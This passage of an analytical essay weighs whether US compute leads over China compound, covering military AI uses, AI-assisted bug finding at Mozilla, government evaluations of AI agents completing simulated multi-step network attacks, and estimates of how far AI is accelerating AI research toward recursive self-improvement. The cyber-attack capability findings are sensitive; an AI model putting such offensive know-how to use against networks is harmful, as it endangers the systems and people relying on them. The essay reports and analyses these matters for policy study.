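Intelligence analysis can make use of more AI copies. Armies collect more video and intercepted messages than their analysts can review, and each recording can go to a different copy.

Planning is harder to speed up this way because nobody can test a war plan before the war. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra computing helps agents most where they can check their own work and barely helps where feedback is missing or late. A thousand AI copies can each write a plan for a naval blockade, but a commander still has to choose one. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military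 Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) suggests that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), may want such tools to compensate for inexperienced officers. If so, the same planning software could be worth more to China than to the United States.

Small drones mostly need their AI on board, because jamming can cut the link to the operator. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 per cent worse on the small chips that drones carry than in the laboratory. He also cites an estimate that AI guidance still raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A Ukrainian company sells the guidance module for $300.

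Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. If AI guidance raised the success rate of all of them from 15 to 75 per cent, the number reaching their targets would rise from 1,350 to 6,750. Once every drone had a guidance module, Ukraine would need better guidance or more drones to raise that number further, and running extra copies of the AI in a data centre would hardly matter. Bresnick points out that computer vision doesn't necessarily need advanced chips, so export controls do little to limit this use.

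### Cyber defence and attack

Cyber operations are the best-documented case. They also suit AI workers best, because nearly all the work happens on computers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the April bugs, 271 of them fixed in a single release and roughly 37 in others.

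Mozilla credits better models and better ways of using them. Its engineers ran many copies in parallel, assigned each one a file to search, and had it write a test to trigger any bug it suspected. The tests filtered out most false reports. The engineers had started with an older model, Opus 4.6, which also found many previously unknown flaws. The model, the software around it and the number of runs all changed within a few months. Mozilla reports no comparison in which the old model searched the same files with the same budget, which would be needed to separate the effects of these changes.

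Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reports different results for two skills. In exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, which is good evidence of a better model.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, both of which save people's time.

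Time was scarce at Mozilla, where more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A defender with ten times as many AI workers may find more bugs than its staff can review and fix. Attackers face limits too. According to Mozilla's logs, Mythos Preview and other models repeatedly tried to escape the browser's protections by a route that an earlier redesign had closed, and more copies trying the same route would also have failed.

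*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares quality with quantity more directly. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 later attempted. Opus 4.6 completed 16 with the same limit of 100 million tokens, so the difference comes from Mythos Preview's better use of its token budget.

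Using more compute also helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. If a tenfold increase added four steps, Opus 4.6 would need about 32 times as many tokens to gain the six steps that separated it from Mythos Preview. In other tests, the AI Security Institute found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones, so a country with better models gets more from the compute it adds.

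The number of AI workers matters more when there are many targets. A country with six times as many can search six times as many programs or attack six times as many networks, even if its advantage against any single target is small. How well this would work in a war is uncertain, because the networks used in tests had no one defending them.

### Whether national totals matter

A government can assign a larger share of its AI workers to defence than its rival does. Suppose country A has 10 million AI workers and assigns 1 per cent to defence, while country B has 1 million and assigns 10 per cent. Each has 100,000 military AI workers, despite A's tenfold national lead. However, B has diverted a tenth of its AI workforce from civilian work, while A has diverted only a hundredth.

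Both governments have ways to set such priorities. According to CSIS, one vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, leads China's Central Science and Technology Commission and its semiconductor group, which helps Beijing redirect resources. Washington can draw on a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion for 2026. Five per cent of that would be about $50 billion, as much as OpenAI committed to spend on compute that year.

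B's strategy stops working when A wants a large military AI workforce:

| Share A assigns to defence | A's military AI workers | Share B needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 500,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 million | 100% |
| 20% | 2 million | impossible |

Military demand looks small so far. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick studied thousands of PLA procurement documents for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In May 2025 one military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. Five hundred requests of that size would total 8,000 chips, or about 0.3 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. The documents don't show how many chips the PLA uses, and they presumably omit its most secret programmes.

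No realistic export control can keep an army from getting sixteen chips. Before 2022, American companies complied with a ban on sales to military users, but resellers inside China still got chips to the armed forces, according to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. CSIS concludes that the US government was right to restrict sales to the whole country. In an older study, CSET also judged that controls on particular buyers were probably not enough.

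Jensen Huang argues that China already has plenty of computing capacity for its military (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*). He is probably right for the uses in these documents. His claim that the PLA would avoid American chips is much weaker, because PLA units keep asking for them.

The controls may affect the PLA more through the quality of its models than through the number of copies it can run. PLA units have requested systems built on DeepSeek and Alibaba models to translate documents, simulate cyberattacks and direct groups of unmanned vehicles. If a chip shortage slows those companies, the PLA will get worse models.

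National totals would matter much more if military demand grew, and cyber defence is a likely reason it would. An enemy could attack banks, hospitals and power companies as well as the defence ministry, and protecting them all might occupy a large share of a country's AI workers. National totals would also matter if military strength depended on the whole economy. Horowitz argues that countries cannot keep military superiority over the medium to long term without an economic base. If A's economy grew by 4 per cent a year and B's by 3 per cent, A's would grow by about 21 per cent relative to B's over 20 years, and A could spend that much more on defence relative to B with the same share of its income. By 2030, though, the gain would be only a few per cent.

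### Weapons research and production

Weapons research could benefit from large numbers of AI workers, since many lines of research can run in parallel. In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz imagines that 10,000 tireless Einsteins might produce materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for laser weapons, or sensors that find submarines. He adds that nobody can know in advance which of these would come, or when. Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and so widen a lead across military technology.

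Military equipment still has to be tested after it is designed. The US Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but didn't clear it for operations until 2019. If AI workers had cut the year before the first flight to a week, the Navy would still have waited about six years. AI might have shortened some of the later engineering too, but not the flights needed to show that the aircraft was safe.

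Production is a bigger problem for the United States. By its August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon's Replicator programme had delivered hundreds of drones instead of the planned thousands, whereas Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands a month. One manufacturer told Steckler that parts cost "literally 100 times more" in the United States, where weapons makers can't freely use Chinese components. AI workers may eventually design cheaper parts and better factories, but in the meantime the data centres they run on can make production harder. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that shipbuilders now compete with AI data centres for the same engines.

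### How quickly armed forces adopt AI

Anthropic argues that military AI will spread quickly. It says that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls the model can field that ability in "weeks, not years".

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory is a reason to expect longer delays. How quickly a military innovation spreads, and who benefits, depends on what it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world with battleships, it used its planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed. Horowitz was writing in 2018 about AI built for single tasks, so his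 theory may understate how easily a general-purpose model fits into existing work.

Anthropic's timetable is plausible where the organisation needed to use a new model already exists. Once Mozilla had built its system for finding and fixing bugs, replacing one model with another was "trivial". The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, so it already had a system in which to use Claude. A cyber unit that had spent years developing good tools and the organisation around them could probably also adopt a new model in weeks.

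To field drone swarms, an army needs much more than a new AI model. It has to buy the drones, train people to use them and keep them out of the way of its own aircraft and artillery. In January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian company that makes autonomous drones called the state of swarming "overstated". Commanders can also take longer to trust new software than to install it. In 2024, while the American navy was fighting the Houthis, a warship captain postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

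War can shorten these delays. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, though it still trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The United States can sometimes move quickly too. A small company won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone in summer 2025, and American forces were using it in combat within a year.

The country with the better models may not adopt AI faster. Horowitz worries that American companies will lead in breakthroughs while the US government falls behind in using them, and that China may get the technology later but adopt it faster. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, also sees the American problem as institutional and argues that scarcity pushes adversaries towards more lethal choices. But the evidence on China is thin. Bresnick reads the PLA's many small, short orders as a way to find out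 cheaply what works, and these orders don't show that the PLA's units can fight with what it buys.

### Amodei's concession about equal AI

Amodei's own argument implies that military power depends on more than the size of the AI workforce. He thought that even with equal AI, China could take the lead through its capital, military focus and industrial base.

His point about capital is the weakest, given the size of the American defence budget. His point about focus is more convincing. Google staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, and the company then said it would not renew its contract. In 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those disputes may have protected things worth protecting, but they also show that Washington can't simply assign the country's best AI workers to defence.

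When a rival has a larger industrial base, keeping AI chips from it can matter more for military power than adding to one's own supply, as in civilian manufacturing. Suppose B has twice as many factories as A, and the production function has equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. If B has one unit of AI labour, A needs two to match its output. If B gets a second unit, no amount of AI labour lets A catch up, because A's factories limit its output. Real weapons production is less rigid than this.

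Bresnick recommends treating the controls as a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time. The United States would need that time to build parts factories, train operators and test new weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered a cut of nearly 74 per cent in its testing office's staff.

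## Estimating what AI workers add to AI research

An AI company can test a new way of training models entirely inside a data centre, whereas the US Navy took years to flight-test the Fire Scout. AI research is also a small profession, with frontier AI companies employing about 10,000 people. By Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate, OpenAI could have run about 7 million AI workers in autumn 2025, equal to roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's labour force. If OpenAI had assigned 1 per cent of them to AI research, they would have outnumbered the frontier companies' human employees seven to one.

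They could have done only some of those people's tasks, but their work would have produced better AI, which could then do more research. This makes AI research the most plausible way for premise 5 to come true. In that case, gains would make further gains easier, and a lead in chips would grow over time.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a company has 100,000 copies of its best model working on research. They propose changes to how the company trains and runs its models, write the code, run experiments and read the results. Most of the ideas fail. One that works halves the computing needed for each token, so the same chips can now run 200,000 copies. Another makes the next model better at designing experiments. Without buying more chips, the company starts the second round with twice as many researchers, each somewhat better than before.

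*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which get more AI research out of each chip, from capability gains, which shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. If copies of a model can do only 90 per cent of the tasks, the other 10 per cent become the bottleneck, and a more capable model then helps more than a more efficient one.

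### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

growth rate of AI efficiency = constant × (researchers)^λ × (efficiency already reached)^−β.

AI efficiency here means how much AI work a given amount of compute can do. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

If λ were 1, ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. λ is usually lower because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it ten times as fast. Adding 70,000 AI researchers to 10,000 human ones would then make progress about 2.8 times as fast, even if the AI researchers could do every part of the job.

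Nobody knows whether AI copies waste more or less effort duplicating work than people do. Copies of one model will tend to have the same ideas, but they can share their results much more quickly than human teams can.

The loop closes when AI does all the research and each gain in efficiency adds copies one for one. The number of researchers is then proportional to efficiency, so the equation becomes

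growth rate of AI efficiency = constant × (efficiency already reached)^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, because the extra copies more than make up for the harder problems. If β is larger, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps rising. With λ = 0.5, no new chips and a first doubling of efficiency that takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
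|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.1 months | 8.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 14.3 months | 17 months | 20.2 months |

Taken literally, the top row leads to infinite efficiency in a little over six years. That can't happen, so some limit must stop the process, but the equation doesn't show where that limit is.

### Estimates of how fast the loop could run

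The research group Forethought has done much of the work on acceleration driven by software alone. In 2025, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put λ divided by β between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They combined this range with guesses about how much full automation would speed up research at first and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

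Those percentages come from judgement as much as from data. The range for the ratio also includes values below 1, at which the loop slows down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that diminishing returns probably would not prevent rapid acceleration, but says the finding relies on limited data and simplified models.

The biggest dispute is over the chips needed for experiments, which the equation leaves out. A researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips. If 80,000 researchers share the chips that 10,000 used before, each gets an eighth as many. Running the AI researchers also takes up chips. They would have to manage with fewer or smaller experiments by choosing them more carefully and making fewer mistakes. Critics of the fast scenarios doubt that this would help much, and expect extra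 copies to add little once the chips for experiments run short.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiment compute. They gathered 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. This approach gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above 1.

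They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more large experiments.

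The result decides what the loop needs in order to accelerate without new chips:

- If the elasticity is above 1, λ has to exceed β, as in the simple equation.
- If it is exactly 1 and researchers count for half of the research input, half of λ has to exceed β. With λ = 0.5, that means β below 0.25.
- If it is below 1, β has to be negative, so that improvements get easier to find as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

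Neither estimate deserves much weight. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second estimate, they therefore assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run stayed the same for a decade, although that number was one of the things they needed to measure.

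Chips matter no less if the critics are right. A shortage of compute for experiments makes a runaway acceleration from software less likely, but it also prevents a country from making up for missing chips with clever AI copies. Export controls affect both the number of AI researchers a country can run and its compute for experiments. With λ = 0.5, a country with six times as much of both would progress about 2.4 times as fast as its rival from the same starting point. With six times the researchers but no more compute for experiments, it might hardly progress faster.

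### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

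Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These speed-ups depend on how slow the original program was, so they don't mean Anthropic now trains its real models 52 times as fast. They do show very quick progress at research with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

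Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. On a scale where 0 per cent is the weak model's own performance and 100 per cent is that of the strong model trained on correct answers, two human researchers had reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had ten times as many hours, but a company that runs many copies can easily supply those hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

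Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude seems useful as a second opinion when a researcher has gone wrong, but it would be a poor replacement for a researcher who is choosing well.

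OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. The company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Agents in its research organisation wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Each researcher was running more experiments than ever in August 2026, though the company also had much more compute than a year earlier.

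By mid-August, those agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Running time isn't the same as work done, but even if the research organisation had 5,000 members, its agents would have run for only about 15,500 eight-hour days each working day, compared with the millions of AI workers that OpenAI's chips could run. OpenAI could give its researchers far more copies, but presumably it sees better uses for the chips. This suggests that the number of copies doesn't currently limit its research, and that better models, more chips for experiments or more people to direct the agents would help more. The situation is changing quickly, though. Before June, the agents' running time was still below that of the human staff.

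### What researchers think AI does for them

Staff estimates are higher than most measurements. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the exact question and say how long people had spent answering it.

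METR, which has timed people on software tasks, has been sceptical of such polls for some time. METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made in a February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own survey (METR, 2026), respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial in which programmers misjudged their own speed.

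An experiment would be better than a survey, but experiments have become difficult to run. When METR (2026) tried to measure the effect again, many developers declined because they did not want to work without AI. Those who depend on AI most were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Other developers used several agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

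Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to get from Anthropic's count of code to the amount of research without asking anyone. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work are moderately good substitutes, eight times as much code implies

√8 ≈ 2.8

times as much research from each person. The answer stays close to that for a wide range of elasticities, for a slightly surprising reason. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers must have moved their time away from coding, and AI must have made coding very much faster for them to produce eight times as much anyway. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, AI has sped up coding by less, but the extra code is more useful.

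The calculation is weakest at its starting point, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and people may be using it to write programs they hardly need. If AI code is 1.8 times as long as a person's would be, Kwa's result falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which some colleagues at METR dispute. The estimate covers only coding agents, so it leaves out any help with ideas or writing.

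When a company's researchers become 2.8 times as productive, its progress speeds up by less than that, because it doesn't have 2.8 times as many chips for experiments. Kwa estimates the speedup with a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which raises the increase in productivity to the power of 0.55. By this formula, the company progresses about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive.

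### Whether AI progress has sped up

The most direct evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, an outside team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, including results from unreleased Anthropic models.

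METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its competitors do.

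METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. AI still couldn't on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life".

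| Estimate | What got faster | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Each researcher's output | 4 | Staff impressions |
| METR survey, March 2026 | Value of each person's work | 2 | Staff impressions |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Each researcher's output, from coding agents | 2.5 | Amount of code and an economic model |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic's progress on tests | 1.9 | Test scores |
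| The same, with all developers' models | Progress on tests | 1.4 | Test scores |

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. In METR's favour, it took no payment apart from free tokens and openly criticised the redactions. Another problem is that the tests consist of well-specified tasks, which AI companies find easiest to improve on, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of them.

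In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Unreleased models' scores make that reading much harder to believe. Mowshowitz also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

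Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling as a threshold, so it matters to the company whether the factor is slightly below or slightly above 2. In July, Anthropic said that its new Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its researchers. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private estimate was only just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

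If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the work of researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Growth in training compute hasn't accelerated, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
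2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't accelerated either, researchers' work must have increased by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about 10 times.

Cotra calls the final number very uncertain. It is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report, but that figure is also an impression. It is far above Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa's estimate is from July and counts only coding. Most of the disagreement is about how much of AI progress comes from researchers. If Greenblatt's formula is right, 3.5 times is enough for a doubling.

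Making researchers ten times as fast is worth more than having ten times as many, because one faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Cotra compares the speedup to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. With λ = 0.5, it would take a hundred times as many researchers at normal speed to have the same effect. AI companies may therefore prefer to run fewer copies at high speed for research, even though the same chips would then produce far fewer tokens.

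### A decisive lead or a gradual one

Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. Full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is at the far end, and nobody has achieved it yet. Rhodium Group sees the fundamental question for export controls as whether achieving it would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether the effects would arrive gradually.

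Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls expect a decisive advantage and believe the United States has a limited time, possibly months, to use its lead in compute. Jensen Huang and his allies expect gradual effects, so they see less risk in selling chips now.

This argument depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. A six-month lead contains a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace if research runs twice as fast, and five years' worth if it runs ten times as fast. METR's estimates are much closer to the smaller speedup, and AI still needs people to decide what is worth trying. Anthropic has also found that when agents write more code, the people who review it become the bottleneck. It expects compounding gains in the near future, with people still setting the direction, but does not rule out full recursive self-improvement.

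The gradual period could be short. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned about this more than their commercial interests would suggest, and Amodei has proposed speed limits.

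METR's result can't settle the question, because one doubling of speed isn't enough to show whether λ exceeds β. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period, so it could run more AI researchers and more experiments even if each improvement was harder to find than the last. Kwa estimates that compute grew about threefold a year. As long as companies can keep buying chips at that rate, AI research could keep accelerating without ever reaching the point where software alone would sustain the acceleration. A country that can't buy the chips would have to rely on the software loop, and the evidence that this loop can sustain itself is still weak.

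## Testing whether a lead grows or closes

People who say that an AI lead compounds may mean that the absolute gap between two countries grows, that the ratio between them grows, or that the country behind needs more time to catch up. These measures can move in different directions. Suppose country A can run 10 million AI workers and country B 1 million, and A's number triples every year, reaching 270 million after three years. The table shows where B would stand after those three years at three growth rates. The time lag is how long ago A had as many AI workers as B has.

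| B's growth | B's AI workers | Absolute gap | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 million | 9 million | 10 to 1 | 2.1 years |
| Doubles every year | 8 million | 262 million | 34 to 1 | 3.2 years |
| Triples every year | 27 million | 243 million | 10 to 1 | 2.1 years |
| Quadruples every year | 64 million | 206 million | 4.2 to 1 | 1.3 years |

The absolute gap grows more than 20-fold in all three cases, even when B is catching up fast. When both countries grow at the same rate, the absolute gap is the only one of the three measures that changes. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence for premise 5, which requires at least a stable ratio or time lag.

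If growth speeds up, the ratio can also rise quickly while the time lag stays the same, so measuring only the lag can miss a growing lead. If B always stays six months behind A, the ratio is 1.7 to 1 when A grows threefold a year, 3.6 to 1 when it grows 13-fold and 10 to 1 when it grows 100-fold.

### Turning a ratio into years

If growth is steady, a ratio converts into time:

years behind = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

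If compute grows threefold a year, a tenfold gap amounts to a lag of about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). The central estimate for the end of 2025 was a compute ratio of 5 or 6 to 1. With the world's stock growing about 2.5-fold a year, that ratio puts China 1.8 to 2 years behind.

Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, about eleven months from now, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute could do all the AI work that its rival can do today, at today's quality.

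The 2.1-year estimate covers only hardware, not better methods, and it assumes that the smaller country can keep adding chips at the larger one's pace, which export controls are supposed to prevent. The 0.9-year estimate doesn't account for the larger country's AI also getting cheaper and better during those 11 months. It also treats lower prices as if they meant lower compute use, which is only partly right.

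A's past growth determines how many years B is behind, while B's future growth determines how long B will take to reach A's present level. With a gap of 5.5 to 1, B would take 4.2 years to reach that level if controls held its growth to 50 per cent a year, even though A was at B's level less than two years ago.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and estimates both for Kimi K3. In July 2026, Kimi K3's backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's capability index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to agents and short programming tasks. This helps explain why Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, in a report quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap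 with U.S.*

To measure the forward-looking gap, the July essay projected that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around 23 December, 8.6 months after that model's release. Moonshot seems to have matched it sooner. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scores 162 on Epoch AI's index, and the essay put Mythos Preview at about 161. The resulting gap of six and a half months is shorter than the low end of the essay's 90 per cent interval. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only mild evidence that Chinese companies are gaining.

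Percentage gaps are harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage depends on where the scale starts. Three per cent of a score of 160 is about 5 points, but if every model's score were 100 points higher, the same 5 points would be less than 2 per cent. Dividing the gap in points by the pace of progress works better. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point gap on that index is about four months of progress.

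The formula also gives a plausible reason why China's models are only months behind although its compute is years behind. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a much smaller ratio than the national one. If compute grows threefold a year and better training methods add another factor of 2.8 (the rate CNAS cites), a ratio of 3.5 to 1 amounts to a lead of about seven months, the same as the average lag that Epoch AI measures. The inputs are rough, so the exact match is luck.

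### What makes a lead grow

Anthropic argues that American AI companies have a "colossal capital advantage" from revenue and financing, while Chinese companies lack both the money and the chips. According to Caixin Global, private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion.

Reinvesting revenue widens the ratio between two countries' chip stocks only if the leader's companies earn more per chip, reinvest a larger share of their revenue or attract more outside money. If every chip earns the same and all companies spend the same share of their revenue on new chips, a country with ten times the chips earns ten times the revenue and buys ten times as many new ones, so the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Better models let American companies earn more per chip on hard tasks, though bottlenecks in other inputs can reduce that advantage. Revenue also can't help a Chinese company much if nobody may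 sell it the chips, so the effect of reinvestment depends partly on the export controls themselves.

A lead could also grow through faster research, because of the feedback from compute to algorithms that Anthropic describes. The record so far doesn't show a growing time lag. But if American progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, even a constant time lag means a growing difference in ability.

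Companies also learn from deployment. Users show them where a model fails, and customers' staff work out which jobs to give it. A company that publishes its model's weights sees less of this, because customers can run the model on their own machines. Anthropic says businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed American ones. AI companies reveal little about how much deployment improves their models, so the size of the effect is unclear.

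China could learn more from deployment in physical industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind and building them into robots, drones and missile targeting, while the smarter American models mostly answer questions in data centres. If that happened, the United States could keep its lead in models for years without leading in their use.

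### What closes a lead

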